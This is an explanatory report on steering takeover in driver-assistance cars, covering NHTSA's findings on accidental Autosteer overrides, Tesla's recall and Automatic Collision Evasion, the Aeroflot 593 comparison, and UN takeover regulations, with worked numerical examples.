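
### Four seconds in a bend

This invented example shows how such a crash can happen. A car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 30 metres per second in the middle of a 3.5-metre-wide lane. The road bends gently to the left with a radius of 2,000 metres, and a barrier stands 3 metres beyond the right-hand lane line. The driver reaches for a dropped phone.

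| Time (s) | What happens | Drift to the right (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The driver's forearm pushes the wheel past the takeover threshold; automatic steering stops and cruise control stays on | 0 | 30 |
| 1.0 | A chime has sounded, but the driver takes it for a phone message | 0.2 | 30 |
| 1.9 | The right side of the car reaches the lane line | 0.85 | 30 |
| 3.0 | The right side is more than a metre over the line | 2.0 | 30 |
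| 4.1 | The car hits the barrier | 3.85 | 30 |

The calculation assumes that the road wheels straighten as soon as the steering stops. Following the bend requires a sideways acceleration of 30² / 2,000 = 0.45 m/s², so the car drifts ½ × 0.45 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds. It travels 124 metres before it hits the barrier.

The driver has enough time to prevent this crash, but has no reason to look up if they believe the car is still steering. Suppose they do notice the drift when the car reaches the lane line, and start steering 0.7 seconds later. If they steer back towards their lane with a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the drift stops at about 1.9 metres, with 2 metres to spare.

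Switching off the cruise control as well would delay the crash only slightly. If the car slowed at 1.5 m/s², it would hit the barrier after 4.7 seconds instead of 4.1, at 23 metres per second instead of 30. The impact would be less severe, but the main benefit would come in the first second, when the driver feels the car slow down.

### What the counts can't show

Logs record steering torque but not the driver's intention, so NHTSA writes that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched off Autosteer. The agency inferred the mistake from what happened next. Some drivers may have meant to steer but not realized that they had to keep steering.

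Nobody can calculate a valid crash rate from the 111 crashes either. Tesla learned of crashes mostly through the cars' mobile data connection, which needs a signal and an undamaged antenna. It largely received data only when an airbag or another explosive-triggered safety device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. Most other carmakers relied on customers to report crashes, so comparing report counts would be unfair to Tesla in some ways and too generous in others. NHTSA therefore looked at the circumstances of each crash as well as the counts.

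To calculate the crash rate for accidental overrides, we would also need to know how many ended harmlessly. If drivers had cancelled Autosteer by accident 100,000 times, 111 crashes would mean about one crash per 900 accidental overrides, compared with one per 90,000 if they had done so 10 million times. Carmakers could estimate the number by searching their logs for overrides that the driver quickly reversed, but they still couldn't tell from the logs what the driver intended.

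In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), into Tesla crash reports that arrived months late. This adds to the uncertainty because the supplemental analysis used reports filed under the same order, and late reports can be left out of a count with a fixed closing date.

Tesla's own safety figures don't settle the matter. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), criticizes Tesla for comparing crashes in its fleet in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The federal category is broader, so the comparison makes Tesla's cars look safer.

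### An airliner that partly disconnected its autopilot

An earlier and much deadlier case happened in aviation in March 1994. Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310, was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong on autopilot when the captain let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy pushed against the autopilot for about half a minute, and it stopped controlling the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft bank. The rest of the autopilot stayed on.

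A light showed the change, but there was no sound. The crew had trained on Soviet aircraft that gave audible warnings, and they didn't notice the light. The aircraft slowly banked to the right. By the time the pilots realized something was wrong, the bank had passed 45 degrees.

The autopilot was still set to hold the aircraft's altitude. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*, the wings must produce 1/cos(*φ*) times their normal lift, which is 1.4 times at 45 degrees and twice at 60 degrees. The autopilot raised the nose to get more lift, and the aircraft lost speed and stalled. The pilots recovered from the first dive but not from what followed, and all 75 people on board died.

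In both the A310 and the Teslas, a person's input switched off automatic control of direction but left another automatic function running. That function also hid the change, since an aircraft that holds its altitude and a car that holds its speed both feel normal at first. But the pilots had far more time than a driver does, because the car in the invented example, travelling at motorway speed, leaves its lane in less time than a crew would need to discuss the problem.

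### Why steering that resists can make drivers passive

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems. Of the systems it tested, only Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to steer, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. The other systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Suppose a driver wants to move over half a metre to give a lorry more room. In the Tesla, they must turn the wheel against the motor until it suddenly gives way, steer the car themselves and then switch Autosteer back on. After doing this a few times, many drivers would probably leave the wheel alone and accept the smaller gap.

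A driver who stops making small corrections loses a reason to watch the road. Fortune (2024) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, as saying that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are "a million miles away." Her research found that people have little left to think about once a system takes over the steering.

The agency measured the resistance but not its effect on drivers' habits. The IIHS survey of owners gives only limited support because it recorded what drivers said they would do.

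A higher takeover threshold would reduce accidental overrides but increase the resistance drivers feel when they take over, so Tesla could not solve both problems by moving the threshold. If steering instead resumes by itself after an override, the system can yield to a light pull without leaving the car unsteered for long.

More broadly, NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that was easy to engage and steered with high authority. It argued that this combination made drivers overconfident in what Autopilot could do.

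### Recall 23V838

Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Electrek (2024), Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring and the crashes but agreed to add warnings. Calling the problem "misuse" puts much of the blame on drivers. The term fits a driver who ignores the road for ten seconds better than one whose knee touches the wheel.

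The remedy was a software update with five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists them:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
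- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

Only the single-pull setting directly addresses accidental overrides. Under the older arrangement, drivers pulled the stalk twice to start Autopilot, and a steering override left cruise control on. With the new setting, one pull starts both Autosteer and cruise control, and a steering override cancels both. The car then slows more noticeably, which is meant to alert the driver that Autosteer has stopped.

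But the setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could turn it off again. NHTSA's testers changed it while driving.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the software remedy. This figure doesn't show how many owners turned on the single-pull setting, so it is very weak evidence of how many cars now slow down after an accidental override.

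### The inquiry into the remedy

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes another investigation, which the agency opened on the day it closed EA22-002. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In five of them, the driver accidentally overrode the steering and the cruise control stayed on.

Those five crashes are 25% of the crashes after the update, compared with 24% of the 467 before it. The similar shares don't prove that the remedy failed, because five crashes are too few to measure a change, and the shares would also have stayed the same if the update had prevented half of every type. The single-pull setting should have cancelled the cruise control, so this type of crash suggests that the setting was off in those five cars or didn't work as intended.

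NHTSA's testers also covered the cabin camera and compared the warnings before and after the update. They found no difference in when the warnings began.

In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly number of cars with the single-pull setting on, its reasons for leaving the setting off by default, and any tests with human participants. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes the setting would prevent. These answers would help show whether the remedy works, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response.

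NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated list compiled from the agency's data, shows the inquiry as open, but its newest entry is from November 2024. The agency has since opened other Tesla cases, including a special investigation of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas (dpa-AFX, *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas*, 2026).

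### What happens to the speed in FSD

The inquiry into the remedy does not cover FSD, which handles speed differently. FSD controls steering and speed as a single function, and Tesla's manual lists manual steering as one way to disengage it, so a steering override should end speed control too. Unless the driver presses the accelerator, the car then slows through regenerative braking, in which the electric motor recovers energy from the car's motion.

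This removes the combination that NHTSA found in the 111 crashes, where the car lost its steering but held its speed. Drivers can still override the steering by accident, though, and in the bend example, a car that slowed at 1.5 m/s² still hit the barrier if the driver did nothing. Sudden slowing can also surprise the driver behind, especially after a deliberate takeover meant only to change the car's path.

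Tesla's newer background feature, which may engage after an accidental override, would protect an inattentive driver much better than a chime. It also makes FSD less of a latch, because the software can now treat an override as a mistake.

### Which alerts reduce mode confusion

Pilots know their automation well and still miss changes in it. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots as they flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked much more at basic information such as speed and altitude than at the indicators showing which automatic functions were on. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the indicator but didn't work out what the change meant for the aircraft.

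Drivers have far less training. In a 2019 IIHS experiment, 80 people watched videos of the instrument display in a Mercedes-Benz with lane centring and adaptive cruise control. Half of them first received a short explanation of the icons. Most people without the explanation struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. Many of those who got it could tell, but often couldn't explain why lane centring had stopped.

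The participants were watching the display because the researchers had asked them to. A driver reaching for a phone isn't looking at the display, so a better icon would help only after something else had caught their attention.

A vibration can alert drivers that they have taken over. In *Good Vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) had pilots monitor a simulated cockpit in which a light, a vibration on the wrist or both signalled unexpected mode changes. The pilots noticed more of the changes, and responded faster, when they felt a vibration than when they had only the light. Other visual tasks did not weaken the effect. A vibrating seat could do the same for a driver, but someone whose hands are in their lap wouldn't feel a vibrating steering wheel.

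Drivers also respond faster to sound than to a visual message alone, by 1.41 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. In that time, the car in the bend example would drift from the middle of its lane halfway to the lane line.

Even an alert that everyone notices may not reduce mode confusion if it doesn't identify what has stopped. A chime can be ambiguous because cars also use chimes for seat belts, messages and low washer fluid. A spoken "steer now" is harder to misunderstand, and drivers can follow it without first working out which functions are on. Drivers feel the slowing produced by Tesla's single-pull setting wherever they are looking, but they may think the cruise control is reacting to a vehicle ahead. Tesla has not published an experiment that tests whether drivers understand the slowing.

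### Does automatic resumption create its own confusion?

Defenders of latching can rightly reply that automatic resumption only replaces one mistake with another, because the system may start steering again when the driver thinks it is off. For example, a driver who steers onto the hard shoulder to stop could relax their grip and find the car returning to its lane. A driver who has just changed course on purpose has good reason to expect the car to stay on the new one.

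The two mistakes usually have different consequences, though. A driver surprised when automated steering resumes was steering a moment earlier, so they are likely to be looking at the road with their hands on or near the wheel, and they can overpower a properly limited steering motor. A driver who accidentally cancels automated steering may have their eyes off the road and their hands away from the wheel, and may not notice the change until the car leaves its lane.

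In the bend example, automatic resumption could keep the car in its lane. If the policy began steering again 1 second after the knock, the car would have drifted about 0.2 metres and would be moving sideways at 0.45 metres per second. Even a gentle correction of 0.5 m/s² towards the middle of the lane would stop the drift after another 0.2 metres, with the car still well inside the line.

Automatic resumption works only if the driver's arm comes off the wheel. A driver who has fallen asleep against it may keep the torque above the release threshold, so the release timeout never starts and the car continues to treat the sleeping driver as the one steering. The system needs a separate check for this case, such as a camera that detects closed eyes or software that detects the car leaving its lane without the driver correcting it.

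NHTSA had no comparable crash rates, so its comparison can't show that cars with automatic resumption crash less often after accidental overrides. Automatic resumption also doesn't make drivers watch the road. On the day it opened the inquiry into Tesla's remedy, NHTSA also opened one into collisions involving Ford's BlueCruise, which stays on through small steering corrections.

For accidental overrides, the case for automatic resumption is still stronger than the case for latching. The most dangerous design is the one in the 111 crashes, which latched the steering off but kept speed control on. A carmaker that prefers a latch can reduce the danger by also ending speed control and telling the driver to steer. One that prefers automatic resumption must make the waiting state just as obvious and let the driver stop the steering from resuming, for example by pressing the brake before pulling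 onto the hard shoulder.

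## Should the car ever resist the driver's steering?

If a dozing driver's arm drags the wheel towards a crash barrier, a car that yields to every pull above the takeover threshold will steer into the barrier. Some designers therefore make the steering harder to override when sensors detect a threat on the side the driver is steering towards. But the same resistance could stop an alert driver from avoiding a danger that the policy has missed.

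### Delaying, weakening and refusing

A car can delay the driver's input by waiting before it gives up control, as in Apple's patent when the driver turns the wheel in the same direction as the motor. It can weaken the input with an opposing torque, which the driver can overcome by pulling harder. Or it can refuse the input, so that the car's path doesn't change however hard the driver pulls.

The table shows how each response would affect the earlier 1.5-metre swerve around the tyre tread. It assumes that the driver applies 4.4 newton metres of torque to the steering wheel, which accelerates the car sideways at 2.5 m/s² if nothing resists, and that this acceleration is proportional to the net torque.

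| Response to the pull | Time to move 1.5 m | Extra distance travelled at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 1.1 s | None |
| Delayed by 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 15 m |
| Weakened by 3 N m from the motor | 1.9 s | 25 m |
| Refused | Never | The car hits the tread |

When a steel shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, a car can block the driver's steering only if its motor is stronger than the driver, which the usual torque caps are meant to prevent. In a steer-by-wire car, software alone could block it.

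### The case for a driver who always wins

The driver may be correcting a software error. In an unverified complaint from November 2025, listed in CarComplaintData's *2025 TESLA MODEL 3 Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, an owner describes FSD turning sharply right on a straight interstate at 60 to 70 mph, with no traffic nearby. The owner, whose hands were already on the wheel, forced the car back into its lane. If the steering had resisted more, the car could have left the road.

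Cars also leave the road with driver assistance on. Lambert (2026), in *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother*, reports that a Tesla Model Y left the road in Alabama and killed a 29-year-old woman. Tesla's redacted data shows that driver assistance was engaged. The data doesn't establish what caused the crash, but the crash is a reason not to assume that the software's path is safer than the driver's.

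NHTSA says driver assistance helps drivers "who must remain fully attentive and in control of their vehicle". A Level 2 car that overrides the driver's steering takes away that control but leaves the driver responsible for the result.

Drivers also need a rule they can learn. Someone who is used to overriding the policy with 2 newton metres of torque may mistake a suddenly heavy wheel for a steering fault, and in an emergency they have no time to work out what the car has detected.

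### The case for resistance

The opposing argument is that the car should sometimes resist because some of the driver's inputs are mistakes. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Tesla driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Drivers can make the same kind of mistake with the steering wheel. In the kick-plate test, some men first turned the wrong way, and some of Gold's drivers swerved onto the hard shoulder for no good reason.

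The argument that the driver knows better doesn't apply when a sleeping or unconscious driver pulls the wheel, because the pull isn't a decision. An alert driver who starts to change lanes may also not have seen another car alongside, which the cameras can detect.

Defenders of resistance need only show that the software is usually right in the rare moments when it predicts a collision and the driver steers towards it, even if the software doesn't drive better in general.

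### A threshold that depends on the threat

A US patent application, *Methods and Systems for a Unified Driver Override* (2023), describes how a car could do this. It covers three kinds of assistance: lane centring with the driver's hands on the wheel, lane keeping, and avoiding an impact from the side. The software sets a separate takeover threshold for steering left and steering right:

1. It combines the active assistance with the side of any threat to choose one of seven modes. Lane keeping and impact avoidance each have a left and a right mode. Lane centring has one for a threat on the left, one for a threat on the right and one for no threat.
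2. It starts from the torque that a driver would need to hold the car on its present curve, allowing for speed, crosswind, the slope of the road and grip.
3. If there is a barrier on one side, it raises the threshold for steering that way. The increase is larger for a barrier it classes as critical, based on the time to impact, the closing speed and the type of barrier.
4. If the driver signals towards a side with no threat, the signal alone counts as an override. With a threat on that side, driver torque has to reach the threshold.
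5. It compares the direction of the driver's torque with the direction of the motor's, and registers an override when the driver reaches the threshold for that side.

The classification can also depend on lane markings and the type of vehicle involved, such as a bus or a lorry, so "barrier" covers more than steel rails. The stated aim is to deter accidental overrides of the assistance.

The application gives no torque values, so this example uses invented numbers. A car is following a left-hand bend that takes 2 newton metres of steering torque to hold, with a crash barrier 1.5 metres from its right side. The software adds 1.5 newton metres to the right-hand threshold if the barrier is more than 2 seconds away and 3 newton metres if it is closer. If the car drifts right at 0.5 metres per second, the barrier is 3 seconds away. At 1 metre per second, it is 1.5 seconds away.

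| Barrier on the right | Threshold for steering left | Threshold for steering right | Emergency pulls to the right that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 N m | 2 N m | 1.5% |
| 3 s away | 2 N m | 3.5 N m | 21% |
| 1.5 s away | 2 N m | 5 N m | 71% |

The last column uses the same distribution of emergency pulls as the earlier threshold example.

A dozing driver whose arm pulls the wheel to the right with a torque of 3 newton metres would override the policy if there were no barrier, but not in the other two cases. Steering away from the barrier stays as easy as before, which is the main advantage of setting the two sides separately.

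Suppose a lorry drifts into the lane from the left and the policy doesn't detect it. The driver pulls the wheel towards the barrier, choosing to scrape it rather than go under the lorry. With the barrier 1.5 seconds away, 71% of such pulls would not register as a takeover, and the motor would keep pushing the car towards the lorry. Yet a takeover threshold of 5 newton metres is only about half of what the UN's 50-newton limit allows.

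If the sensors did detect the lorry, the system might raise the left-hand threshold too. None of the seven modes covers threats on both sides, which is when the driver most needs to choose between them. The starting value is also a problem on a straight, level road with no wind, where holding the car's course takes almost no torque. A designer would have to add a minimum threshold so that the lightest touch doesn't count as an override.

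### Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion

Tesla announced a more forceful system, Automatic Collision Evasion, with FSD v14.3.9 on September 4, 2026. This background feature, which can act after an accidental override, starts FSD while a person is driving manually, even if FSD wasn't engaged beforehand. *Tesla FSD 14.3.9* (Schock, 2026) reports that the owner needs an FSD licence or subscription and a car with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer.

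*Tesla's latest software update is a biggie* (eastexsteve, 2026), a forum post, reproduces the release notes for update 2026.27.5, which list two situations. In the first, a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not avoid it. In the second, the driver isn't paying enough attention, for example while reaching towards the back seat, or may have disengaged FSD unintentionally. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), which reproduces the notes for a build released on September 9, includes only the second. Tesla may have removed the collision trigger from that build or just shortened the text.

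According to Gear Live's article *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026), which cites the website Not a Tesla App, the manoeuvre is also limited to divided roads and speeds below 85 mph (137 km/h). Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* adds that the steering must be working and that no pedestrians or cyclists may be nearby.

The driver has fewer ways to stop this feature than to stop automatic emergency braking, which doesn't steer. The table's middle column comes from Tesla's owner's manual (*Collision Avoidance Assist*), and the right-hand column comes from Gear Live and Schock.

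| Driver's action | Automatic emergency braking | Automatic Collision Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A sharp turn stops it | Only steering forcefully against the car stops it |
| Brake pedal | Pressing and releasing the pedal stops it | The car brakes harder, but the manoeuvre continues |
| Accelerator | A hard press stops it | No effect |

The car ignores the accelerator, responds only partly to the brake, and resists the steering until the driver pulls hard enough. This is plausibly because startled drivers often stamp on a pedal, and cancelling a swerve halfway could leave the car between two lanes and pointing the wrong way.

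The brake switches FSD off if the driver started it, but not if FSD started itself, at least during the manoeuvre. A driver surprised by a moving wheel therefore has to know whether FSD started itself to know what the brake will do. The safety rules for comma.ai's openpilot avoid this problem by requiring the brake to return control to the driver at any time.

FSD also keeps driving after the evasive manoeuvre, so the manoeuvre ends in a handback the driver never requested. A driver who thinks the danger has passed and the automation has switched off might then let go of the wheel while believing they are in control, or steer against the car without realizing it is still steering itself.

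As of September, Tesla had not disclosed whether drivers could turn the feature off or how it decides that steering is safer than braking, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. Gear Live adds that Tesla had not explained what the car does when every option is bad, or published how often the system is wrong. Neither the release notes nor these press reports give the force needed to stop the manoeuvre.

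### Older systems and the evidence of benefit

Some cars already assist with emergency steering. Mercedes-Benz's Evasive Steering Assist, for example, waits for the driver to start a swerve and then adds torque in the same direction. Because the driver chooses whether to swerve and which way, the system has little reason to resist them.

Tesla's Autopilot already had its own evasive manoeuvre. Tessie's *APP_w329_evasiveManeuver* describes the alert that records it and notes that the driver can prevent the manoeuvre. The alert has an incidence below 0.01%, but we don't know what that is a percentage of, so we can't convert it to a rate per mile. The car displays no message, so some owners may not know that the manoeuvre happened.

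Blind spot intervention is closer to the patent application's idea because it acts against the driver. If the driver moves towards a vehicle alongside, the car brakes or steers to prevent a collision. The 2026 Model Y passed NHTSA's tests of this function and of lane keeping. A pass shows that the car performed as required in a planned test, but not how many crashes the function prevents or how often it resists a driver for no reason.

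Della Penna and colleagues' simulator experiment provides better evidence that resistance can help. The steering wheel resisted turning towards an object, but drivers could still go left or right, so the result is stronger evidence for steering that discourages a collision than for steering that chooses the escape route.

### When the car, the sensor or the driver is wrong

Wrongly detecting an obstacle does more harm in a car that steers than in one that only brakes. Teslas have a history of phantom braking, or slowing sharply for no reason. Notebookcheck reports that it led to hundreds of complaints to NHTSA, and that the agency closed its investigation in July 2026 after reports had fallen to a handful. A driver can often recover from false braking by pressing the accelerator. But a car that swerves at 2.5 m/s² from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after 0.8 seconds, barely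 longer than the 0.7 seconds that disengaged drivers took to begin steering.

A threat-dependent threshold makes this worse because the same false detection can cause the swerve and make it harder for the driver to correct. Designers keep the override separate from the neural network to prevent this. They could restore some of that separation by requiring a second kind of sensor, such as radar, to confirm the threat before the threshold rises, but this wouldn't work in a car that relies on cameras alone.

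Suppose the obstacle is real but the torque sensor reads only 60% of the true value. A threshold of 2 newton metres then requires 3.3 newton metres of torque from the driver, which most drivers would manage in an emergency, but a threshold of 5 requires 8.3, which many would not. If the brake also cancels the automated steering, these drivers can still cancel it by braking. If Automatic Collision Evasion detects forceful steering through the torsion bar, a sensor fault could disable the driver's only means of cancelling it. A sensor that reads too high causes the car to abandon a necessary swerve halfway through.

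A torque threshold is bad at recognizing panic, which is supposed to be the best case for resistance. In the kick-plate test, the men pulled harder when they first turned the wrong way, averaging 5.9 newton metres, compared with 4.4 when they first turned the right way. If both sets of pulls have a standard deviation of 1.1, a threshold of 5 would let the driver take over in 79% of the runs that began with a mistake but only 29% of those that began correctly. Some of the harder pulls may have been attempts to correct the first turn, but a hard pull still doesn't show that the driver is right.

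If a driver turns too far, limiting the steering would make more sense than blocking the takeover. A dry road usually allows about 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. With the wheelbase and steering ratio in Dataspeed's code, and ignoring tyre slip, a car travelling at 30 metres per second reaches that limit when the steering wheel is turned about 21 degrees. The motor could resist turning beyond that angle while leaving the driver free to choose the direction. The angle would be smaller on a wet road, so the car would need to estimate the grip. It would also have to stop resisting in a skid, because the driver may need to turn the wheel much further to recover.

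An unconscious driver can exceed a torque threshold through body weight alone. If 4 kilograms of an arm's weight rests on the side of the rim, it applies about 7.5 newton metres of torque, more than most of the emergency pulls in the kick-plate test. No threshold can block that arm and still yield to an ordinary driver, so the car needs evidence other than torque.

### Who should have the final say?

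The answer depends partly on how often the car would resist a driver who is right. Suppose that, over some amount of driving, people mistakenly steer towards a real barrier ten times, and resistance prevents eight of the crashes. Suppose also that each time the car resists correct steering because it detected a false threat, there is a 5% chance of a crash. Resistance then prevents more crashes than it causes if there are fewer than 8 / 0.05 = 160 such false threats. With 400, it would cause 20 crashes and prevent eight. These numbers are invented, but a carmaker could measure the real ones by running the threat detection in customers' cars without letting it affect the steering, and checking how often it would have resisted a driver who turned out to be right. Without such figures for Automatic Collision Evasion, outsiders can't tell whether its resistance prevents more crashes than it causes.

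Even a favourable count wouldn't justify refusing an alert driver's steering at Level 2. A brief delay or a modest opposing torque gives a mistaken driver time to reconsider and still lets a driver who is right steer the car. That holds only if weaker drivers can overcome the resistance and the brake always ends it. The brake doesn't always end Automatic Collision Evasion, and Tesla hasn't published enough to judge whether weaker drivers can overcome it.

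Resisting the driver's steering is much easier to justify when the car has strong evidence that the driver is asleep or unconscious, because the driver is not making a decision that the car would overrule. The safest response would usually be to slow down and stop, as Toyota's Emergency Driving Stop System does. If the driver wakes up and presses the brake, the car should give the steering back.

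## What do the rules require, and how is it established who was in control?

Carmakers set most takeover thresholds and release timeouts themselves, even under the most detailed rules. Two UN regulations deal directly with takeover, one for Level 3 systems and one for Level 2. They apply in the European Union and other places that have adopted them, where an authority must approve a car model before it goes on sale.

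### Overriding a Level 3 system

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads. The driver's steering input must override the system once the input passes a "reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must combine a force with a duration, and it must vary with the driver's attentiveness, among other things. The regulation doesn't specify the force or the duration, so the manufacturer chooses both and justifies them to the organization that tests the car for approval.

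A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task. The mirror and head criteria cover a driver who is checking the next lane. A carmaker could therefore accept a light, brief pull on the steering wheel from a driver who is watching the road but require a harder, longer one from a driver looking at a phone.

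A steering override normally switches the system off, which is latched disengagement. The car must not then switch automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. This rules out the combination in NHTSA's 111 accidental-override crashes, where automatic steering switched off but cruise control stayed on. The car must also sound a warning when the system switches off, unless it has already sounded one for a takeover request.

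A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control, but this switches the whole system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering, which protects someone who brakes suddenly while holding a tablet in both hands.

The regulation also allows the system to resist the driver in limited circumstances. If the driver's input creates an imminent risk of collision, the system may weaken or suppress it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. These clauses are hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, according to which the driver can always override the system.

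### When the Level 3 driver doesn't respond

The car must keep checking that the driver is available. At least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car must warn the driver at once and issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

The request must become more urgent within 4 seconds and include a warning that the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately. The clause sets no maximum wait, so the manufacturer decides how much longer the car waits.

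Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that they are available. If each stage runs its full length, the rules allow the car to start stopping after 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds at the earliest. At 30 metres per second, it travels 1,650 metres in that time. This is less alarming than it would be at Level 2, because a Level 3 system must handle the driving throughout.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the hardest the car should brake here, takes another 7.5 seconds and about 110 metres. The request must therefore come at least 410 metres before the end. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study took 25.7 seconds, by which time the car would have stopped.

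For an unplanned event, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation sets no minimum warning time for these cases.

A driver who responds to the request can switch the system off just by taking hold of the wheel while attentive, without having to pull against the motor.

### Overriding and resuming at Level 2

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. A steering input must override the automated steering, and the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons, the same limit as in Regulation 79. The override clause sets no minimum effort or duration.

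The regulation lets the system stay active while the driver steers, as long as the driver's input has priority. After the driver brakes, speed control must stay off until the driver takes a separate action to restart it, but it resumes by itself after the driver uses the accelerator.

No such rule exists for steering, so a carmaker can choose latched disengagement or automatic resumption. If it chooses automatic resumption, it also sets the release threshold and timeout. The closest requirement is that the system must not switch rapidly between active and standby when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, but the requirement gives no numerical limit.

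The regulation is also less strict about leaving the cruise control on. When the driver switches the system off, the car may not automatically switch to another system that steers or controls speed. But a steering override only has to suppress the steering assistance, so the text doesn't clearly prohibit a car from holding its speed after the driver cancels that assistance by accident.

The attention warnings do not solve that problem either. The car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, repeat the warning more strongly within 3 seconds and begin stopping within another 10. In the earlier example of an accidental override in a bend, the car hit the barrier after 4.1 seconds, so a driver who looked away at the moment of the override would crash before the first warning was due.

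| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to override the steering | Manufacturer chooses | At most 50 newtons |
| How long the input must last | Manufacturer chooses | No rule |
| After a steering override | System switches off | Manufacturer chooses latching or automatic resumption |
| Release threshold and release timeout | Not needed, because the system latches off | Manufacturer chooses |
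| Braking | Switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise starts a takeover request | Ends speed control until the driver restarts it |
| Resisting the driver | Allowed if the driver's input creates an imminent collision risk | Driver's input has priority |
| Driver doesn't respond | Car starts to stop at least 10 s after the takeover request | Car starts to stop at most 10 s after the first stronger warning |

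### What the drafters still had to settle in 2019

Negotiators at UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the talks on Regulation 157, seem to have agreed on how to switch the system on before they agreed on how drivers could take over. UNECE's *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (January 2019) recorded a consensus on the conditions for activation and on the driver's presence.

That same month, CLEPA and OICA, the suppliers' and carmakers' associations, submitted their *ALKS manual control matrix (version 3)* (2019), which set out criteria for judging whether a driver's actions show that they control the car and intend to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' index, *UN Regulation No. 157*, lists an industry paper on driver input in April and revised examples of how the system should react to different inputs in July. Germany submitted its own paper on deactivation a week later. The papers' titles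 show which questions were open, but not which side wanted the driver's input to count more easily.

The final text separates control from intent, much as the proposed matrix did. Pressing the brake shows that the driver wants to slow down, but not that they are ready to steer, so the car prompts them to take over instead of switching off automated driving.

### Rules in the United States and China

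The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 171. NHTSA mostly acts after problems appear, through investigations and recalls.

New federal work in 2026 has concentrated on higher levels of automation. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Pressing the brake pedal is the least ambiguous way to take over, so removing it makes sense only where nobody has to be ready to drive. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the government was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Neither effort is aimed at takeover thresholds or release timeouts in Level 2 cars.

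At the start of 2026, China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance (its term for Level 2 systems) and a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems were both still drafts.

### What the car must record

At Level 2, the driver is responsible even when the system is steering. At Level 3, responsibility for the driving can pass between the system and the driver within a second, so investigators need a record of each transfer.

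Regulation 157 therefore requires a dedicated event log, and the system may not start unless the log is working. The car must record:

- each activation
- each deactivation and its cause, such as the off switch or a steering override
- each takeover request and its cause, such as a planned event, a fault or an unavailable driver
- any weakening or suppression of the driver's input
- emergency manoeuvres, stopping manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions

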